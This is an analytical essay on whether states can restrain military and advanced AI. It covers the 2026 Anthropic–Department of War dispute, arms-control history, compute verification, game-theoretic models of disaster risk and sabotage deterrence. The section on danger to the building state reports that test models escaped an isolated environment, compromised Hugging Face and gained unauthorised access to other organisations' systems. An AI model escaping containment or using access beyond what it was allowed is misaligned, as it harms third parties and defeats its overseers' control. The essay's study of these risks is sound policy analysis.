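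In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the US defence department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many of his other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a risk to the military supply chain or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

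In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's AI is not reliable enough to power them and that proper safeguards do not exist yet. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable. He opposed mass domestic surveillance more on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values.

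On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and the department formally named it a supply chain risk in early March. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, wrote in support of the decision that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and wanted a role in approving operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that the company wanted any part in operational decisions and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message that criticised the department.

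The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The department's strongest point was that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. It could make that point without showing that autonomous weapons were safe. Anthropic accepted the principle but replied that it was free to decide what it would sell.

Federal courts have since reached different conclusions, because the department had relied on two separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She found that the company could not access its models once the military had them, and noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a danger. But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

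On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority held a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. It attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case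 Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, a wider list than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations.

### When one supplier refuses and others sell

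Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI still lists mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among its red lines, and it told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation.

The contract bars the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or department policy requires human control. The department can therefore largely set the limit itself, though OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. The technical limit may be stronger, because OpenAI runs the models on remote servers and does not install them on weapons. Armies want autonomous drones mainly to keep operating when the communications link fails,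 which a drone that depended on a remote server could not do.

By 1 May the Department of War had agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks, according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in such contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these companies obtained limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

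Hegseth was right that he could buy elsewhere, although switching took time. The military kept using Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. By November, Michael said, the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944 had even less effect on the development of the bomb.

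One company's refusal is unlikely to stop a government from getting the model it wants, even when most suppliers have moral objections. Suppose five companies can make a good enough model and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the government finds a seller about two times in three. If the government punishes one company for refusing, and each of the other four then has only a 50 per cent chance of refusing, it finds a seller among them about 94 per cent of the time. The appeals court's ruling could have that effect, since the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

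Companies do not decide independently, however. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits in February, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If staff at several companies insisted on the same limit, the chance that all the companies refused would be much closer to the chance that any one of them did. Anthropic also went public after its refusal, on 19 November, and its shares closed above the offer price that day, which may make refusal look less dangerous to other companies.

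Even if these companies all refused, it would have little effect on the drones in Ukraine. Those drones are guided mostly by small image-recognition programs that run on the drone itself, and seven companies entered a single trial of such programs.

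## Does the historical pattern apply to advanced AI?

The programs that guide Ukraine's drones do one small job, while advanced AI would be able to do most of the intellectual work that military power depends on, at or above the level of human experts. Some people argue that nobody can prevent its adoption because it will give its owner a decisive advantage, and states pursue decisive advantages even when their citizens object. The Mechanize essay makes a version of this argument about AI that replaces human workers.

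The history of submarine warfare and city bombing fairly well supports the claim that decisive advantages override objections, although few weapons have ever been decisive. That history is a guide to advanced AI only if AI gives such an advantage and resembles earlier weapons in the features that determined whether restraint lasted. Those features were how large the advantage was and how quickly it came, what substitutes were available, how easy it was to check on a rival, how dangerous the weapon was to its owner, and who made the decision.

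### How large and how sudden the advantage would be

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology improves many activities at once and spreads slowly through all of them. Allan Dafoe, whose theory gives competition the main role in the spread of technology, did not expect AI to behave like a single new weapon.

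In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning ray. Richard Gatling, the inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Instead, armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of ships' guns, none of which won a war by itself. Electricity also transformed the factories that supplied the armies. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was making 30,000 a year by the end.

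These changes took decades. The British fleet had radio in 1900 but only a patchy worldwide network in 1914, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

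Electrical technology spread slowly among militaries, but some countries gained more from it than others. Before the First World War, Russia nearly kept pace with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in military radio because it lacked a strong electrical industry. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans intercepted detailed Russian orders sent by radio and captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a broad base of engineers and firms that understand it. On this account, AI could give one country a very large advantage, but rivals would have years of warning.

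They rely on a single technology, electricity. Engineers had to work out its uses and redesign factories and ships around it, which accounts for much of the delay. AI differs in an important way because it may be able to do a growing share of that redesign itself, and the argument for a sudden lead rests on this possibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, considers what would happen if AI took over AI research. It suggests that even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year, and that the first state to achieve this might then develop a "superweapon" and hold a lasting monopoly on power.

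Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in November 2026 that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A forecast of the 2050s therefore looks too late for the technology itself, though it may still hold for its adoption by armies.

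How much AI can shorten military work depends on how much of that work is thinking. Suppose a new aircraft takes four years of design, software and planning, then six years of building factories, testing and training crews. AI that did the thinking ten times as fast would cut the total from ten years to 6.4. Suppose a cyberattack takes nine months of finding weaknesses and writing code, and one month of other work. The same AI would cut the total from ten months to 1.9. A sudden lead is therefore more likely in cyber operations than in anything built in a factory.

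AI has already made cyberattacks faster, but not much more inventive. In its report on the year to August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI had made attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The agency's head, Richard Horne, said that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Attackers could instead find old weaknesses on a much larger scale. On 24 November the agency published advice about automated attack tools, which mostly try weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

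AI has so far resembled electricity, improving many ordinary tasks without adding a wonder weapon. But attackers adopted AI tools within months, far faster than navies adopted radio. Anyone can download several of these tools free, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, so they give no state a lasting lead. Many attackers also used cheap models with public weights, so their attacks are weak evidence about what a far stronger system could do if one government kept it to itself.

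Between nuclear powers, a lead would have to be even larger to be decisive. A state facing defeat could threaten to use its nuclear weapons, so an AI advantage would also have to disable them, for example by locating every missile submarine. Advanced AI might do that, but nobody has shown that it would.

### Whether narrower AI could do instead

A weapon is easier to give up when it has a substitute, and the obvious substitute for advanced AI is less advanced AI. A program that recognises tanks, translates intercepted messages or schedules repairs does not need to match human experts at everything. Armies have also so far made little use of much existing AI. Ding and Dafoe think that a wide pool of engineers who can adapt AI to specific military jobs matters more than star researchers or the most advanced models. If they are right, a country could do without the strongest systems and still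 get much of the military benefit.

A substitute can have this effect even if it is not quite as good. In the earlier example of a secret race, a rival needed at least a 0.78 chance of catching a cheater when winning was worth 10. If narrower AI could do enough of the same job to reduce the value of winning to 4, a 0.33 chance would be enough.

Narrow programs cannot replace human researchers, however, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the sudden lead to come from AI that can. A state with such AI could also use it to improve its narrow programs, and would soon overtake a rival that had stopped at the present level. Narrower AI is therefore a good substitute only while both sides hold back.

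The line between the two is also hard to draw. A general model restricted to one task may be the same program as the unrestricted one, and its owner could remove the restriction quickly. An agreement that allowed narrow AI would need to define "narrow", and the most useful systems would be those closest to the line.

### What an inspector could count

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Dasdan compares AI with the weapons that states have managed to limit and rates it the hardest case on all eight features compared.

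| Feature | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible in part | Possible, by enrichment level | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software that outsiders cannot observe |
| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low, since leading brings prestige |
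| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to react | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Source of pressure | Military | Military | Military and economic |

The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and several of them overlap. AI's extreme strategic value, the impossibility of separating its uses and the pressure from two sources all follow from its value to both business and armies. Some of the historical ratings also make earlier weapons look easier to limit than they were. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme inside a civilian drug enterprise, so biological facilities were not easy to observe in any useful sense. Few governments with nuclear weapons regard conventional ones as an adequate replacement, which is one reason they have kept their nuclear weapons. AI is probably harder to limit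 than most earlier weapons, but a score of eight out of eight overstates the difference.

The entry for verification is the most important and most open to dispute. Satellites cannot detect software, but developers train the strongest models on many thousands of specialised chips, in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and buildings. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on the same idea when it restricted large radars. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want rivals to make their data centres more open to inspection, so that neither side mistakes ordinary commercial work for a bid for dominance.

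Dasdan expects this approach, known as compute governance, to become less effective over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train models of the same quality with less computing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in early 2025. If the requirement halved every year, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, and a cheater could hide that many in an ordinary office block. Governments could lower the limit each year, but the rule would then cover more and more ordinary businesses.

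Inspectors who count chips also learn little about what the chips are doing. The same data centre might run a bank's records, a weather forecast or the training of a dangerous model, and an owner could describe any large use of electricity as commercial. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference would learn commercial and military secrets, the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms talks. Inspecting computing power could probably support a limit for some years, and would work best while the strongest systems still need very large buildings. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it as easily as any other file, so the limit would have to apply before training ends.

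### Danger to the state that builds it

Gas and germs could harm the side that used them, but advanced AI may threaten its owner more seriously because its makers might lose control of it. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but the AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems.

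The game used earlier for bargains between rivals can include this danger. Let *a* be the probability that adopting advanced AI ends in disaster, and let C be the payoff in that case. W and R are still the payoffs from winning and from mutual restraint. Even a state that could cheat without any risk of detection would do at least as well under mutual restraint when

(1 − a)W + aC ≤ R, which is the same as a ≥ (W − R)/(W − C).

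If winning is worth 10 (W), keeping the bargain 3 (R) and disaster −100 (C), the chance of disaster, *a*, must be at least 7/110, or about 0.064, to remove the incentive to cheat. A government that believed the chance was 7 per cent would not want to cheat, so a bargain would not need inspectors. Few of the weapons in earlier cases offered similar protection against cheating. If narrower AI reduced the value of winning to 4, a chance of disaster of about 1 per cent would be enough to deter cheating.

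However, the condition depends on how likely a government believes disaster to be, and the real chance matters only through its effect on that belief. A state that put the chance at 2 per cent would expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 from going ahead, well above 3, and would build the system even if the real chance were ten times as high. Present estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), puts the median estimate among machine-learning researchers she surveyed at a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity.

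Governments may also have very different ideas of tolerable risk. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of about three in a million on the chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the world. Hendrycks and his co-authors contrast this figure with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who share that attitude might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

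The danger also does not deter a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether one side builds the system or both do. Let the payoff from a race that ends without disaster (P) be 1, and the payoff from being left behind (S) be −5. A state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | −24 |
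| The state builds | −12 | −19.2 |

If the rival holds back, the state should too, since mutual restraint is worth 3 to it and building alone is worth −12. If the rival builds, the state does slightly better by building as well, because it faces the risk of disaster either way and building keeps it from being left behind. A higher chance of disaster makes every outcome except mutual restraint worse, but it does not change this choice.

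Grace describes a game of the same kind, in which each side does best by copying the other. In her version, the side that builds more takes the other's wealth, and there is an even chance that everyone loses everything. She points out that mutual restraint is often stable in games like this, because neither side gains by breaking a promise that the other is keeping. Talking to the rival therefore seems a good strategy in theory. Mutual restraint is not stable in an ordinary arms race, where each side gains by cheating.

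Joining a race may also raise the chance of disaster, since hurried teams test less. If it raises the chance from 20 to about 25 per cent in the example above, building is no longer the better reply to a rival that builds. In one of Grace's models, a state's work on safety is half as useful to its rival as to itself, and the state does best to put all its effort into safety even while the rival races. The state gives up an even chance of building the system first, but it gains more by making the rival's system safer. Grace calls these models flawed and offers them mainly to show that the answer depends on numbers nobody knows.

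Dasdan reaches a gloomier result by treating racing as the better choice whatever the rival does. On Dasdan's scale for comparing coordination problems, AI scores about 3,981 if people take the catastrophic risk seriously and about 1,000 if they discount it. But a state that takes the risk seriously has less reason to race, so the danger should make agreement easier in at least this respect. Dasdan answers that leaders see falling behind as certain and immediate, and disaster as only possible and distant. That may well be true of many leaders, and it would make their beliefs the main obstacle to agreement.

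Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to how a government could live with the danger of losing control of advanced AI. They deter an enemy without being used, so states could adopt them and still refuse to fire them. Advanced AI does little for its owner until it runs, and a model may escape control during testing, as one of OpenAI's did. Restraint would therefore have to come while firms are still developing the system, and states have seldom stopped developing weapons they thought would be decisive.

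### Firms as well as governments

Governments ordered battleships, poison gas and atomic bombs, and could halt the work by no longer paying for it. Private companies are building advanced AI, mostly for civilian customers, so they would still have commercial reasons to improve it if a government promised not to use it in war. Each commercial advance would still add to what that government's armed forces could do.

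Competition has already changed at least one developer. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then set up a company that capped investors' profits, and later became a public benefit corporation to remove the limits on raising money. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but no pause followed. Dasdan cites both as evidence that voluntary restraint cannot last in a race.

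Having many developers also tends to leave the decision to the most optimistic one, because a single company can create the danger however cautious the others are. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

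A government can fine firms, close them or imprison their managers, which it cannot do to a rival state. Some people inside the industry would welcome more control. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay whose proposals for legislation included measures to manage the pace of frontier AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Several companies have said they would pause if their systems advanced faster than their safeguards. According to MeriTalk, the office of US senator Bernie Sanders complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

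Grace thinks the commercial pressure is weaker than people assume, because societies have often slowed or forgone valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Biologists who had learned to combine the DNA of different organisms organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed guidelines that prohibited some experiments. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace also cites nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She adds that even a technology nobody opposes can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

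These are good counter-examples to the idea that profit alone makes a technology unstoppable. Countries with different cultures reached similar rules on human genetics without a treaty, so companies in one country did not take business from those in another. The examples are weaker evidence about rival states, because most are civilian technologies that offered no quick way to defeat an enemy, and society delayed several of them without giving them up. Grace also lists nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, but says that these may not be useful. Her evidence makes it plausible that governments could restrain firms if the governments wanted to.

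### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that the great powers would agree to a moratorium. Armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without reliable checks each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence instead. If a state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project through covert action and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. They expect that no state would try, knowing this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it against critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

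The proposal does not depend on trust, patience or moral scruples, and data centres are large, fragile targets. It also gives states that doubt AI is dangerous a reason to hold back. But it needs good intelligence as much as a treaty does. A rival would have to pick out the dangerous project in time from many similar commercial ones, then attack it successfully. A false alarm could start a war, much as the mistaken belief that Iraq had hidden weapons helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

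History gives mixed support to the assumption that states would attack a rival's AI project. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States had a far stronger reason to stop the Soviet bomb, but the Truman administration disowned an official who suggested starting a war. A nuclear power might likewise put up with a rival's data centre. Governments might be more willing to launch a cyberattack they could deny, though an AI project could recover from one within weeks.

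### Limits under discussion in late 2026

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would make it a crime to build superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do either. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial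 superintelligence* (2026).

The bill treats AI as a weapon to refuse at the development stage. It draws the kind of clear line that Schelling recommended, but "a broad range" of tasks leaves room for dispute about whether existing models already cross it. The ban would bind only the United States at first. Sanders and Casar want the country to seek international agreements and use export controls against other countries, so they accept that a ban in one country is not enough.

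Congress has not passed the bill. Democrats won both houses in November, but a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the same speech he announced that his administration would call all AI "super intelligence", so the remark is weak evidence of his views on systems that exceed human ability and better evidence that he doubts the case for slowing down.

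His administration prefers voluntary promises. In June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Such promises may reduce the chance of an accident, but they do not bind foreign competitors or stop any company from building a more powerful system.

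On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a G20 agreement called the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims: AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check on developers, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes that leaders will agree to it at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but has admitted that the world cannot wait until then to act.

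The compact would regulate how companies build AI and leave states free to adopt it, so governments that want the military benefits could sign it without giving up much. Its central phrase is weak in the same way as "meaningful" human control in the Geneva talks, because each government can decide for itself what control requires. But the first duty on the list also protects the state that accepts it, since no government gains from an AI that it cannot stop. Britain therefore has a better chance of agreement than it would if it asked states to give up an advantage.

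The American government does not yet share Britain's concern. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, and that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The AI Security Institute describes itself as "highly uncertain" whether AI will advance beyond human control, and a president who wants to race can treat that uncertainty as a reason to continue.
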